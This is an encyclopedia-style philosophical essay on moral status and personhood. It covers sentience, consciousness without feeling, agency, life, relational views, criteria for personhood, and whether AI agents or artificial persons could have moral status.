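# The moral status of other minds, and whether a person's suffering counts for more

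## What it means for a being to matter morally

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that there are reasons to treat it in certain ways whatever the effects on anyone else. This is the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, and most writers on the subject use it or something close. The concept comes up in disputes over animal experiments, meat, abortion, embryo research and the care of people with severe cognitive impairments. Almost everyone agrees that ordinary adult humans have moral status, but people disagree about which other beings have it and whether all the beings that have it count equally.

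Some beings with moral status are also persons, roughly meaning that they are self-aware and rational. Many people believe that a person's suffering matters more than an animal's. This belief could be about how much persons suffer, how much their suffering counts, or what others may do to them.

A being matters morally if it matters for its own sake. Someone who destroys a beautiful painting may wrong its owner, or whoever else had a claim on it, but not the painting itself. Kicking a dog could be wrong because it upsets the dog's owner or because it hurts the dog. As the bioethics chapter *Moral Status* points out, only the second explanation gives the dog any moral status.

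Immanuel Kant offered a subtler explanation that also gives the dog no moral status of its own. He argued that people who are cruel to animals may grow cruel to humans. If that is the only reason cruelty to animals is wrong, people have a reason to treat dogs as if they had moral status, but only for the sake of humans. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, doubted that cruelty spreads in this way among people who can tell an animal from a person. He asked whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around. He also described a case to which most indirect explanations don't apply. You feel like snapping your fingers to some music, but you know that, through a strange causal connection, the snap will kill 10,000 contented cows that nobody owns. If snapping your fingers would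 be wrong, the most likely reason is that the cows matter morally in their own right.

### The basic terms

A fingernail has no moral status, so nobody needs a reason to cut it up and throw it away. Anyone who did the same to a being with even very low moral status would need a justification.

A *moral patient* is any being with moral status. A *moral agent* is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for its actions. A healthy adult is both. An infant is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, so hurting her is wrong even though she cannot yet do wrong herself. A dog, if it has moral status, is also a patient but not an agent. Only agents have obligations, but they can have them toward beings that will never have any in return.

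*Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. A dog that feels pain is sentient, and so is an infant who enjoys being warm. *Welfare* is how well or badly things go for a being, and a being has an *interest* in whatever can make its welfare better or worse. The infant has an interest in warmth even though she doesn't know what warmth is. In *All Animals Are Equal* (1986), the philosopher Peter Singer contrasts a stone with a mouse. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road doesn't harm the stone's interests, because a stone cannot suffer and has no welfare. A mouse does have an interest in not being tormented. A car is a slightly harder case, since it "needs" fuel and runs badly without it, but an empty tank is not bad *for the car*. People who think plants are more like the mouse than the car tend to think that plants have moral status.

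*Person* is the most confusing of these terms because it has three senses. In everyday speech it means a human being. Much of the philosophical literature uses it as a psychological term. *Suffering and Moral Status* (McMahan, 2021) applies it to any individual above some threshold of psychological capacity, with at least a minimum of self-consciousness and rationality. An ordinary adult is a person in this sense and a newborn is not, though hardly anyone doubts that newborns have moral status. Other writers use "person" for any being with full moral status, the highest ordinary degree of it. That makes it true by definition that persons have full moral status, whereas the psychological sense leaves open whether self-consciousness and rationality give a being that status.

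Usage varies for "moral status" too. Many writers treat "moral standing" as a synonym, but in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan says that a being has standing if it counts at all, and that its status is how much it counts. McMahan distinguishes the terms differently. He imagines an animal that can feel pleasure and pain but has no memory, desires or expectations, so that nothing connects its mind from one moment to the next. Its pain is bad, and there is a reason to stop the pain for the animal's own sake. Yet McMahan thinks it would make no difference if the animal vanished and an exact duplicate took over its pleasant experiences. He says that the animal has moral standing but lacks moral status, because its experiences matter but the animal itself does not. On the broader definition used here, it has moral status because there are reasons to act for its sake. McMahan grants that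 he is only choosing terms, but a reader who misses the difference in usage will think he denies that there are such reasons.

### Two readings of moral status

If a being matters for its own sake, then at a minimum, according to Clarke and Savulescu (2021) in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, an act that harms it is bad in at least one respect, and any justification of the act as a whole must take the harm into account. Moral theories disagree about what taking it into account involves.

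Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. For them, a being has moral status if its welfare counts toward that total. A dog's pain counts according to its intensity and duration, alongside everyone else's pains and pleasures. Singer takes the underlying principle from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism: "Each to count for one and none for more than one." The principle gives equal weight to like interests, but it does not require identical treatment. Singer notes that it is meaningless to talk of a pig's right to vote, since a pig cannot vote. Equal weight also does not protect a being from harm. If hurting it would spare others more pain than it causes, total welfare is greater if it is hurt, and utilitarians hold that its moral status has been respected as long as its pain was counted in full.

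On the non-utilitarian reading, a being's moral status gives others reasons to act for its sake. These reasons come before any calculation of the best overall result and may conflict with it. Some concern the being's welfare, while others concern something else about it, such as its autonomy, the capacity to run its own life. Agents *owe* it to the being to act on these reasons, and an agent who ignores them without justification not only acts wrongly but also *wrongs* the being.

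If a doctor could secretly run a painful experiment on one patient and use the results to spare five others the same pain, a simple utilitarian would say the doctor should do it, assuming no side effects. A non-utilitarian can agree that this would result in less pain and still object that the doctor has an obligation to the patient that helping other people does not fulfill.

Utilitarians can also speak of wronging a being, so the two readings differ less than they seem to. On the utilitarian reading, one wrongs a being by leaving its interests out of the sum or discounting them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, utilitarianism can accommodate this way of speaking but does not need it. An earlier version of the entry included "such that it can be wronged" in its definition of moral status. The current version reserves that idea for the non-utilitarian reading, so both camps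 can accept its definition.

Choosing between the readings also does not settle whether some beings count for more than others. Kagan points out that both a utilitarian and a believer in rights can give animals and people the same status. The believer in rights would then forbid harming innocent animals just as he forbids harming innocent people.

### Strong reasons without high status

Several things besides a being's moral status can strengthen the reasons to help it. So even if everyone ought to save a child before a rabbit, it doesn't follow that the child has the higher status, though she may well have it.

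A special relationship can give someone a moral reason that doesn't come from another being's moral status. It may be worse for a parent to kill his own child than to kill a stranger's child, but nobody concludes from this that the two children differ in moral status. Every moral agent has a reason not to kill the child because of the child's status, and the parent has a second reason that only a parent has. Reasons that come from status are impartial, so they would apply to an intelligent Martian as much as to a neighbour.

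The size of the benefit also matters. Singer and McMahan both hold, on different grounds, that death is a much smaller loss for most animals than for an ordinary adult human. Anyone who agrees has a much stronger reason to save a human than a rabbit, even if they believe the two have the same status. (McMahan does think their status differs, but he needs a separate argument for that.) The same goes for harms short of death. Locking a healthy adult inside one house for years harms her more than it harms a cat, because she has plans and relationships that reach beyond the house. *Moral Status* treats this as a case of equal consideration leading to unequal treatment. The human's interest in liberty counts for more because she has more at stake, even when the cat's interest is not discounted.

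McMahan lists further complications. One of two sufferers may deserve to suffer, or may be liable to it because of something he did. Fairness may favour whoever is already worse off. Effects on third parties can also be decisive.

Comparing two beings reveals a difference in moral status only if everything else is equal: their relationship to the helper, the benefit, the side effects and what they deserve. Real choices between humans and animals almost never meet this condition, so philosophers rely heavily on invented cases. Everyday convictions call for caution for the same reason. Someone who is certain that a drowning child should be saved before a drowning dog may be responding to the child's greater loss, her parents' grief, loyalty among humans or a real difference in status, and the certainty alone is not enough to tell which.

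### The same injury to a dog and to a woman

Suppose a car hits a woman and her dog, each has a broken leg, and there is only one dose of painkiller. The dose would end the suffering of whoever gets it. Most people would give it to the woman. If they say she should have it because she is a person, they could be making any of three different claims.

The claim may concern the *amount* of suffering. The same fracture can be worse for the woman than for the dog, and McMahan describes several reasons why. Pain deprives her of more, since while it lasts she cannot work, think or enjoy most of what she normally enjoys. It may also affect more of her later life, for example by leaving her afraid of roads for decades. Her understanding of what has happened can make her suffering worse or better. She may realise that she will never dance again, or she may take comfort, as the dog cannot, from knowing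 that a surgeon will set the bone. Suppose the injury is 15 units bad for her and 10 units bad for the dog. She gets the painkiller, but each of the dog's units has counted as much as each of hers, and the same reasoning would give the dose to the more badly hurt of two women. For this reason, *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, written to help donors choose between causes that benefit different animals, treats a species' capacity for welfare as separate from its moral status.

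The claim may instead concern *weight*. Suppose the injury is equally bad for the woman and the dog, at 10 units each, including its effects on later life. If equal suffering counts equally, tossing a coin might be the fair way to choose who gets the dose. If a person's suffering counts double, her 10 units count as 20 and she gets it. She would still get it if the dog were suffering more than she was, at 15 units, but at 25 the dose would go to the dog. A higher weight therefore gives her an advantage without giving her absolute priority. Measuring pain more accurately would not settle whether she should have this advantage, because two observers could agree on every fact about both nervous systems and still disagree about it.

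The claim may instead concern *rights*. The painkiller case hardly illustrates these, because nobody in it proposes to injure anyone. Suppose instead that the woman and the dog are both healthy, and that someone could spare others 30 units of suffering by deliberately breaking the leg of one of them, which would cause 10 units. If weighing the suffering settles the matter, breaking the dog's leg is permissible. So is breaking the woman's, even if her suffering counts double, since 20 is still less than 30. Ruling out breaking the woman's leg requires a *constraint*, a moral bar on treating a being in some way even when doing so would produce more good overall, such as a right not to be injured for other people's benefit.

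A constraint is different from a very large weight, even though many who believe in constraints allow that they give way when enough is at stake. Suppose that breaking one woman's leg would save five other women from the same injury. Whatever weight a person's suffering has, it applies to all six women, so the five outweigh the one, but the constraint still forbids breaking her leg.

A theory can therefore answer the questions about weight and rights separately. Nozick described a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, an animal's suffering counts as much as a person's would in an ordinary utilitarian sum, and anyone may sacrifice the animal for a greater total benefit, but strict constraints protect people from the same treatment. Nozick thought the position too minimal, and he doubted that utilitarianism was a complete account of morality even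 for animals. *Moral Status* presents a similar view, which gives equal weight to the comparable interests of all sentient beings and the strongest rights to persons. Kagan thinks that animals have a lower status than people, and he says the difference might be that people have rights that animals lack, stronger versions of the same rights, or interests that count for more.

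## What a mind needs in order to matter at all

Questions about weight and rights arise only for a being that has moral status. On almost every view, the dog with the broken leg has it and the car that hit her does not. Philosophers disagree about trees, robots and some imaginary creatures, and they have proposed several conditions for moral status. A being might need to be able to feel, be conscious, have goals, be alive, or have a relationship with someone.

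Each condition can be proposed as sufficient for moral status, necessary for it, or both. If the ability to suffer is sufficient, everything that can suffer has moral status, including a dog, but an oak might still have it for some other reason. If the ability to suffer is necessary, only things that can suffer have moral status, so an oak does not. Most of the philosophers discussed below agree that sentience is sufficient and disagree mainly about whether it is necessary.

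### Sentience

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question to ask about animals was "Can they suffer?" Singer built this into an argument about interests, and *Moral Status* gives a detailed version of it. A being that can feel pain has an interest in not feeling it, and the suffering an act would cause seems to be a reason against the act. There is no good ground for ignoring that reason because of the kind of being that suffers, so sentience is sufficient for moral status.

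The chapter's main example resembles Nozick's example of the ownerless cows. Someone beats a wild bird to death for no reason, and nobody will ever find out. The beating is still wrong, and a bird is not a person, so a being can matter without being a person.

Showing that sentience is also *necessary* takes a further argument. Singer called the capacity to suffer and enjoy "a prerequisite for having interests at all". *Moral Status* argues that to have an interest is to have a stake in how things go from one's own point of view. Wanting food, for instance, involves tending to feel satisfied when one gets it and frustrated when one doesn't. If that is right, a being that can feel neither satisfaction nor frustration has no desires, and no interests that anyone could set back.

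*Sentientism* is the view that sentience is necessary and sufficient for moral status. It has many supporters, and *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) adopts it as a working assumption while granting that other views exist. Sentientism denies moral status to infants born without the higher brain, who will never be conscious. *Moral Status* accepts this result. Many people will find it hard to accept, but it is not a clear counterexample, because there is no consensus about the status of humans who are incapable of consciousness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

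### Consciousness without pleasure or pain

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Someone looking at a grey wall is conscious, though the experience may feel neither good nor bad. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, imagines creatures whose experiences never feel good or bad. He calls them Vulcans, after the mostly unemotional species in *Star Trek*. Chalmers's Vulcans see, think and act. They may want to advance science or help others because they judge these things important, but they feel no pleasure when they succeed and no disappointment when they fail.

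Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan, a conscious being that feels no pleasure or pain, just to shorten a drive by an hour. He thinks killing a Vulcan is roughly as bad as killing a human. If he is right, sentience is not necessary for moral status, or even for full moral status.

He is less sure that consciousness is necessary. He tests this with philosophical *zombies*, beings as much like humans as possible except that they have no experiences. If a runaway trolley had to hit either one conscious human or five zombies, he would save the human. He has no clear intuition about choosing between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, but in practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies.

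Chalmers also has an argument about Vulcans that relies less on a single intuition. He imagines humans whose pleasures and pains are all extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is odd that the small further step to no feeling at all should make a huge moral difference. If they matter only a little, then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than people who feel things strongly, which Chalmers finds monstrous too. The argument has some force, but it may also count against his own view, because if consciousness can fade by degrees, which philosophers dispute, a barely conscious being is only a small step from an unconscious one.

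Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, defends sentientism against the objection based on Vulcans. He warns that Vulcans are easy to imagine wrongly. An injured motorcyclist under an anaesthetic that blocks all bodily sensation can still be pleased that he survived. A Vulcan cannot be pleased even in that way, so anyone who pictures a Vulcan scientist quietly enjoying a discovery is not picturing a Vulcan. Smithies also points out that destroying a rainforest for convenience would be monstrous, although he thinks a rainforest matters only because of its effects on other beings. Perhaps Vulcans matter in the same way.

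In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Andreas Mogensen (2025) answers the rainforest comparison by stipulating that no sentient being values the Vulcans. Killing them to provide treats for hamsters still seems wrong to him, and the comparison fails for anyone who agrees.

Smithies has a better case in the Blob, an alien that drifts along the ocean floor. It has sensations and can even think "That is red", but it doesn't care whether red things are present, or whether it goes on existing. It is hard to see how anyone could benefit or harm it. More red things would not make its life better. Smithies explains this with the *resonance constraint*, an idea from the philosopher Peter Railton. Under this constraint, something is good for someone only if they would find it at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. Nothing attracts the Blob, so nothing is good for it, and consciousness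 is not sufficient for moral status.

Chalmers thinks that any creature capable of conscious thought matters, but he concedes that he is unsure about a blob that has only occasional experiences of brightness. He tentatively suggests that any consciousness brings partial moral status and that conscious thought brings full moral status. The blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) takes a position in between. Even if nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for it, missing out on all the goods of feeling may be a misfortune, and others would have strong reasons to give it feelings if they could.

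The Blob is a Vulcan by Chalmers's definition. Yet the Vulcan scientist seems to have a much stronger claim to moral status, and the most obvious difference between them is that the scientist is trying to do something.

### Goals without feeling

Some philosophers think a being with goals matters even if it has no experiences. Kagan imagines a planet of robots that evolved naturally and have families, art and politics, but no experiences. A scientist from Earth captures a small one and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would be wrong for the scientist to continue. The pleading mother makes the example vivid but less reliable, because it is hard to picture her without imagining that she feels distress.

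Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), reach a similar conclusion without relying on sympathy for a robot. One leading theory of welfare holds that a being's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied. Most theories of desire hold that a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to guide action, and need not involve feeling. Together these theories imply that a being can be better or worse off without feeling anything.

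Their main example is the *language agent*, a program that uses a language model to record its observations and goals as text and to plan its actions. One such agent, in a simulated town, started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. On this reasoning, if the agent really wants the party to happen, cancelling the party would be bad for the agent.

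The natural reply is that nothing can feel bad to the agent, because it has no experiences. Walter Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* (2026), compares the agent to a plant. Health is plausibly good to have, and one plant can be healthier than another, but it doesn't follow that plants have welfare. In his view, goods such as health, knowledge and satisfied desires add to welfare only in a being that can feel.

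Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test what feeling adds by imagining a zombie with ordinary human goals and giving it one unchanging experience, a plain white visual field. This seems to make no difference to whether reaching its goals benefits it. They then replace the white field with a constant mild pleasure, unconnected to anything the zombie does, and think this makes no difference either. Veit objects that the pleasure is not tied to the zombie's goals. He thinks that if the zombie felt satisfaction when it reached them, we would agree that reaching them was good for it.

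That is a reasonable answer, but Veit also accepts that a person can benefit from a desire that comes true while she is asleep and feels nothing. He explains that the desire is hers because she has consciously felt it at some point. He thinks that a desire she could never become aware of would be alien to her, and that satisfying it would do her no good. So he requires her to have a conscious connection to the desire, but not to feel satisfaction when it is fulfilled.

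Another question is what counts as a desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't enjoy it and sees no good in it. It would be strange to say that a broken radio harms him. Smithies concludes that an urge gives someone a reason to act only if feeling lies behind it. Quinn thought the man lacks the belief that something good will come of turning on radios. A Vulcan scientist does believe that something good will come of science. So Quinn's example shows that an urge alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that feeling is what's missing.

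Mogensen agrees with the sentientists that a being without feelings cannot be harmed or benefited, but he thinks that others can still *wrong* it. Suppose someone secretly puts meat in a vegan housemate's stew because the housemate needs the protein. This may do her good, but it wrongs her, because she has the authority to run her own life. If people owe one another this kind of respect for reasons that have nothing to do with welfare, they could also owe it to an agent with no welfare. Mogensen imagines such an agent, Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot and acts on her own considered judgments without ever feeling joy or sorrow. His argument needs the non-utilitarian reading of moral status, because a being with no welfare adds nothing to the total that utilitarians count.

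Mogensen leaves open whether Artemis would also have to be conscious. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue from John Rawls's political philosophy that a being with no experiences could even be a person.

Mogensen treats the capacity for welfare and the capacity for self-government as each sufficient for moral status. A newborn qualifies through the first and Artemis through the second. On a view like this, showing that a being feels nothing is not enough to show that it lacks moral status.

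### Being the subject of a life

The American philosopher Tom Regan objected that Singer's approach gives weight to a being's pleasures and pains but does not protect the being itself. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Regan argued that some animals have value as individuals because each is the *subject of a life*. Such an animal has beliefs, desires, memories, emotions and some sense of its own future. It acts to get what it wants, and its life can go well or badly for it. Regan thought normal mammals aged one or older clearly qualify. He held that all who qualify have equal value and a right not to be treated as mere resources.

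Regan offered this condition as sufficient but not necessary. If it were necessary, it would exclude newborn babies, who can feel pain but probably have no sense of their future, and the animal McMahan imagined, whose mind has no connection from one moment to the next. Regan did not draw these conclusions and urged giving infants the benefit of the doubt. His condition works better as an account of which beings have strong rights than as a test for mattering at all.

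### Being alive

An oak grows or withers whether or not anyone has a use for it, whereas a car's needs come from its owner's purposes. The philosopher Richard Kraut, whom Mogensen discusses, holds that living things flourish by developing properly and fully. If flourishing is what makes a being's life go well, plants have a good of their own, and perhaps others have reasons to respect it.

If being alive were enough to matter morally, weeds and bacteria would matter as well as trees, and anyone who pulled up a weed or took an antibiotic would need a justification, though possibly a very slight one. Requiring life would exclude every robot, even one that could suffer terribly, which seems arbitrary.

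A plain weed on a planet that nobody will ever visit is a better test of whether plants have moral status than a tree, because people also value trees for their beauty, their age and the animals that live in them. A defender of plants has to say there would be some reason, for the weed's own sake, not to crush it. A sentientist will say that the weed can be damaged but that nothing matters *to* it. Chalmers takes seriously the possibility that plants have moral status, and adds that if a tree can have partial moral status, presumably a zombie can too.

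### Standing in relationships

Sentience, consciousness, agency and life are all properties of the being itself. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2026), David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh object to starting from properties. They say that standards such as rationality, sentience and species membership have tended to exclude animals, marginalised humans and machines from moral consideration. This is harder to believe of sentience than of the others, since Bentham and Singer used it to argue for including animals. In an earlier paper, *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013), Coeckelbergh focused instead on moral relations and on what makes it possible for people to ascribe moral status.

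Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) apply the relational approach to chatbots in *Alignment Is Not Enough*. They argue that nobody can verify whether an AI system has experiences, so a test that requires proof of experience will exclude every AI system in advance. Meanwhile, millions of people form attachments to these systems. They propose four tiers for assessing relationships between humans and AI, along with "relational impact assessments" of products such as AI companions. They do not claim that current systems are conscious.

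Much of their evidence, however, concerns harm to people. They cite research which found that users' mental health got worse after the company behind the companion app Replika changed its chatbots' personalities. This harm is a good reason to regulate such changes for the users' sake, but it doesn't give the chatbot moral status any more than an owner's grief gives moral status to a painting.

The more general objection is that if moral status required relationships, a friendless being would have none. Beating the wild bird to death is still wrong, even though it has no owner and nobody will miss it. The same goes for an orphan whom everyone has forgotten. And if relationships were sufficient for moral status, an orchid would acquire it because someone loved it, to borrow an example from Veit.

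A relational theorist could reply that the attacker forms a relationship with the bird by encountering it, but he could encounter a stone in the same way. If he may kick the stone but not beat the bird, the difference seems to be that the bird can be hurt, which is a property of the bird. The chapter *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) also argues that moral status depends on properties rather than relationships, though it emphasises rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness. Those could be sufficient, but requiring them would exclude newborns and probably the bird.

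The relational approach is more plausible as an account of how people recognise moral status than of why a being has it. Someone who lives with a dog may notice things about its mind that a stranger would miss, but the dog could feel pain before anyone took it home.

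## What makes a mind a person

A dog can matter morally without being a person. In the psychological sense, a person is a being whose mind has certain capacities beyond those needed to matter morally. Philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about which capacities these are, and many think that having them brings the strongest moral protections.

### The main criteria

John Locke gave the best-known definition of a person in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, as a thinking, intelligent being that has reason and reflection and "can consider itself as ...". Such a being need not be human. Locke retold a story about a parrot that could hold a sensible conversation, and he thought people would call it a very intelligent parrot, not a man. Locke was mainly interested in responsibility. It is fair to punish someone for an old crime only if he is the same person who committed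 it, and Locke thought he is the same person if he is still conscious of having done it.

Immanuel Kant thought the essential capacity was autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as the capacity to set ends by practical reasoning. A hungry dog goes after the food in front of it, but a hungry woman can ask whether she should eat food that belongs to someone else, and can decide to stay hungry. Kant held that autonomy gives every rational being a dignity that others must respect, and that rational beings may treat beings without autonomy as mere means.

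In a 1971 paper, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a being is a person only if it has *second-order volitions*, meaning that it wants particular desires to be the ones that move it to act. He described two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants his desire to stay off the drug to win, while the other doesn't care which of his desires wins. Only the first has a second-order volition. Frankfurt called a being with no second-order volitions a *wanton*. Wanting to have a desire isn't enough, since someone might be curious about what craving heroin feels like without wanting to give in to it.

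Michael Tooley and Mary Anne Warren were both writing about abortion. In 1972, Tooley used "person" to mean a being with a serious right to life. He argued that a being has this right only if it has the concept of a self as a continuing subject of experiences and believes that it is such a self. He reasoned that violating a right usually means frustrating a desire, and that a being with no concept of a continuing self cannot want to go on being one. The link between rights and desires is the weakest step in the argument, because a baby who inherits a house seems to have a right to it even though she has no idea what a house is.

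Warren, in 1973, listed five traits:

- consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain
- reasoning, meaning the ability to solve new and fairly complex problems
- self-motivated activity
- the capacity to communicate about indefinitely many topics
- a concept of oneself, and self-awareness

She did not require all five. She thought that consciousness and reasoning might be enough by themselves, and that a being with none of the traits is certainly not a person.

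Daniel Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) proposes six conditions and argues that the later ones depend on the earlier ones. The first three are that a person is rational, has states such as beliefs and desires, and is treated by others as having them. Dennett thought these three go together and are easy to meet. Anyone playing against a good chess computer predicts its moves by treating it as a rational player that wants to win, and even a potted ivy "wants" light to some small degree.

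Dennett's fourth condition is reciprocity: a person can treat others in the same way and so has beliefs about their beliefs. The fifth is verbal communication. Dennett followed the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that to tell someone something, a speaker must intend the listener to recognise what the speaker is trying to do. If a man leaves a broken dish out for his wife to find, she may learn that their daughter broke it, but he hasn't told her. The sixth condition is a special kind of self-consciousness. People can be held responsible only for what they know they are doing, because only then can they explain their reasons or be argued out of them. Dennett included Frankfurt's second-order volitions in this condition. Someone who sets out to change his own desires has to reason with himself, and perhaps threaten or bribe himself, as he would another person.

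Dennett thought all six of his conditions for being a person were necessary, but he declined to call them sufficient. In his view, "person" describes an ideal that human beings only approach, and any threshold for counting as a person would be arbitrary.

### A chimpanzee, a dolphin, a sleeping adult and a two-year-old

These criteria give the same answer for a healthy adult who is awake, but much less consistent answers in other cases. Some of the answers are guesses because nobody knows enough about the minds involved.

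| | Chimpanzee | Dolphin | Sleeping adult | Two-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes, if an unused capacity counts | Doubtful |
| Kant | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Not yet |
| Frankfurt | No | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Tooley | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| Warren | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Dennett | No | No | As nearly as anyone | Not fully |

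The best-known evidence about self-awareness in animals comes from mirrors. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup reported that he had put dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees already used to mirrors. When they woke and saw their reflections, they touched the marks. Diana Reiss and Lori Marino reported in 2001 that two dolphins at the New York Aquarium used a mirror to inspect marks on their own bodies.

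An animal that recognises itself in a mirror seems to know which body is its own. Locke and Tooley required more of a person, an awareness of being the same individual yesterday and tomorrow, and research suggests that children can have the first kind of awareness without the second. Most children recognise themselves in a mirror by about the age of two. In a 1996 study, Daniel Povinelli and colleagues secretly put a sticker on children's heads and a few minutes later showed them a video of it happening. Most of the four-year-olds reached up for the sticker, but two-year-olds generally did not. So a chimpanzee or a toddler might pass the mirror test and still not be a person in Locke's sense. But a two-year-old can want avocado tomorrow, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and that seems to require at least a dim idea of her own future.

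Frankfurt's criterion is stricter for animals. He thought that all of them are wantons, as are small children, and Dennett could think of no plausible counterexample. But a counterexample would be hard to recognize. A man can say he wishes he didn't want to smoke, but a chimpanzee that felt the same way about one of its desires would have few ways of showing it.

Dennett was more generous to animals about reciprocity. He used to think that a being without language could not have beliefs about beliefs, until he asked people for counterexamples. One man wrote that his dog wanted the chair he was sitting in, so she scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. This looks like deception, though Dennett noted that she may only have learned that scratching brings her master to the door. He came to think that beliefs about beliefs don't require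 language. Chimpanzees and dolphins still fail his test for personhood, because he also required verbal communication.

A sleeping adult raises a different problem. In dreamless sleep she isn't reasoning, setting ends or considering herself as anything, so she remains a person only if having these capacities is enough, even when she isn't using them. This is difficult to reconcile with Locke, who wrote that if Socrates awake and Socrates asleep do not share the same consciousness, they are not the same person. Tooley added that someone who is temporarily unconscious keeps the right to life if she would want to go on living were she awake. But if unused capacities count, it becomes less clear which capacities to exclude. The sleeper only has to wake up, while the two-year-old needs a few more years of growth, and philosophers disagree about whether the potential to develop a capacity counts.

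Some of the disagreement in the table is less deep than it looks, because the criteria were meant to answer different questions. A being could be too simple to blame for anything and still have a strong claim not to be killed. Frankfurt wanted to explain free will, so his calling a small child a wanton doesn't imply anything about how people may treat her. Tooley was asking which beings have a right to life, and he accepted that newborn babies lack it. Dennett mentions that when doctors declare someone insane, others stop holding that person accountable but still treat them as a person in most ways.

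### Borderline persons and near-persons

The philosopher David DeGrazia doubts that there is a sharp line between persons and other beings. In a 1997 paper on great apes and dolphins, he treated personhood as a cluster of traits, including self-awareness, rationality, language, sociability and moral agency. A being with enough of these traits is a person, but there is no fact about exactly how many are enough. Ordinary great apes and dolphins have some of the traits to a considerable degree and lack others, and DeGrazia calls them *borderline persons*.

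In a 2012 book on personhood and animal cognition, Gary Varner divided sentient beings into three groups. Persons have a biographical sense of self and can think of their lives as stories, which he believed requires language. *Near-persons* cannot do this but do have a robust, conscious sense of their own past and future. Merely sentient beings live in the present. Varner's candidates for near-persons included great apes, dolphins, elephants and scrub jays, which remember what food they hid, where, and how long ago.

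Better experiments could settle whether a dolphin is a near-person by showing whether it has a conscious sense of its own past. But no experiment could show whether one of DeGrazia's borderline persons is really a person, just as counting a man's hairs won't settle whether he is really bald. If DeGrazia is right that there is no precise line, it would be odd for a huge difference in moral protection to depend on which side of it an ape falls.

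### Persons without feelings

Locke wrote that persons are capable of happiness and misery, and Warren included the capacity to feel pain in her list of criteria for personhood. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a person need not be able to feel anything. Their argument starts from John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, which asks how citizens who disagree deeply about religion and philosophy can live together under fair rules. Rawls needed a conception of the person that these citizens could share without first agreeing on a theory of the mind or the soul, and he called such a conception "political" rather than metaphysical.

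Rawls held that citizens are free and equal because they have two *moral powers*. The first, the capacity for a sense of justice, is the ability to understand and apply the principles of justice, and normally to be moved by an effective desire to act from them. Someone who had only the second power would not recognise that other people's claims count independently of her own. That second power, the capacity for a conception of the good, is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue an idea of what is worthwhile in one's own life, and without it a person would have no ends of her own for cooperation to serve. Rawls considered having both powers necessary and sufficient for counting as a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice.

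To have a sense of justice, a citizen has to understand a principle, such as equal basic liberties, and work out whether a proposed law violates it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that Rawls doesn't require any particular experience to accompany this. The sense of justice also involves a desire to act justly, which is harder to separate from feeling. On some theories, wanting something involves being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, so a being without feelings couldn't want anything. On the theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on, wanting requires no feeling. A political conception is supposed to be neutral in disputes like this one, so it cannot simply be based on the assumption that wanting requires feeling.

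Howells-Whitaker and Lazar concede that this reply is a little too clever on its own, since Rawls may have thought it too obvious to mention that persons have feelings. So they also examine each power separately and conclude that neither requires feeling.

They do not think that current AI systems have the two powers, or that future models will develop them on their own, but they think developers may soon be able to design systems that have them. They have in mind agents with lasting memory and stable commitments. Something that exists for only a few minutes might conceivably suffer, but they are unsure whether the idea of a person who exists so briefly makes sense.

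They set out four ways to respond to the possibility of such persons:

- *Revise* Rawls's conception by adding that persons must be sentient. They object that this builds a disputed philosophical theory into a conception meant to do without one.
- *Reject* the conception because it has this consequence. Lazar briefly defended this option in earlier work, but he and Howells-Whitaker now think that divided societies have special need of a conception their members can share.
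- *Extend* to artificial persons the same rights and responsibilities that humans have. They think the differences are too great, for example in what it takes for each kind of person to go on existing.
- *Rethink* what persons owe one another, counting the systems as persons without assuming that they should be treated as humans are.

They think all four may be defensible and tentatively prefer to rethink. Extending human rights unchanged would cause trouble. For example, if an artificial person could make a thousand copies of itself before an election, a rule of one vote per person would let it decide the result.

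I find the argument more convincing as a reading of Rawls than as an account of moral status in general.

Rawls offered his conception for questions of political justice, and did not mean it to explain, for example, why animals matter. Someone who agrees with Veit that nothing can go well or badly for a being without feelings will say that an artificial citizen could keep every rule and still have nothing at stake. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can answer that it would have ends, and that others would owe it a justification because they could advance or obstruct those ends. Mogensen's case for Artemis, the agent who acts on her own judgments without joy or sorrow, relies on much the same thought.

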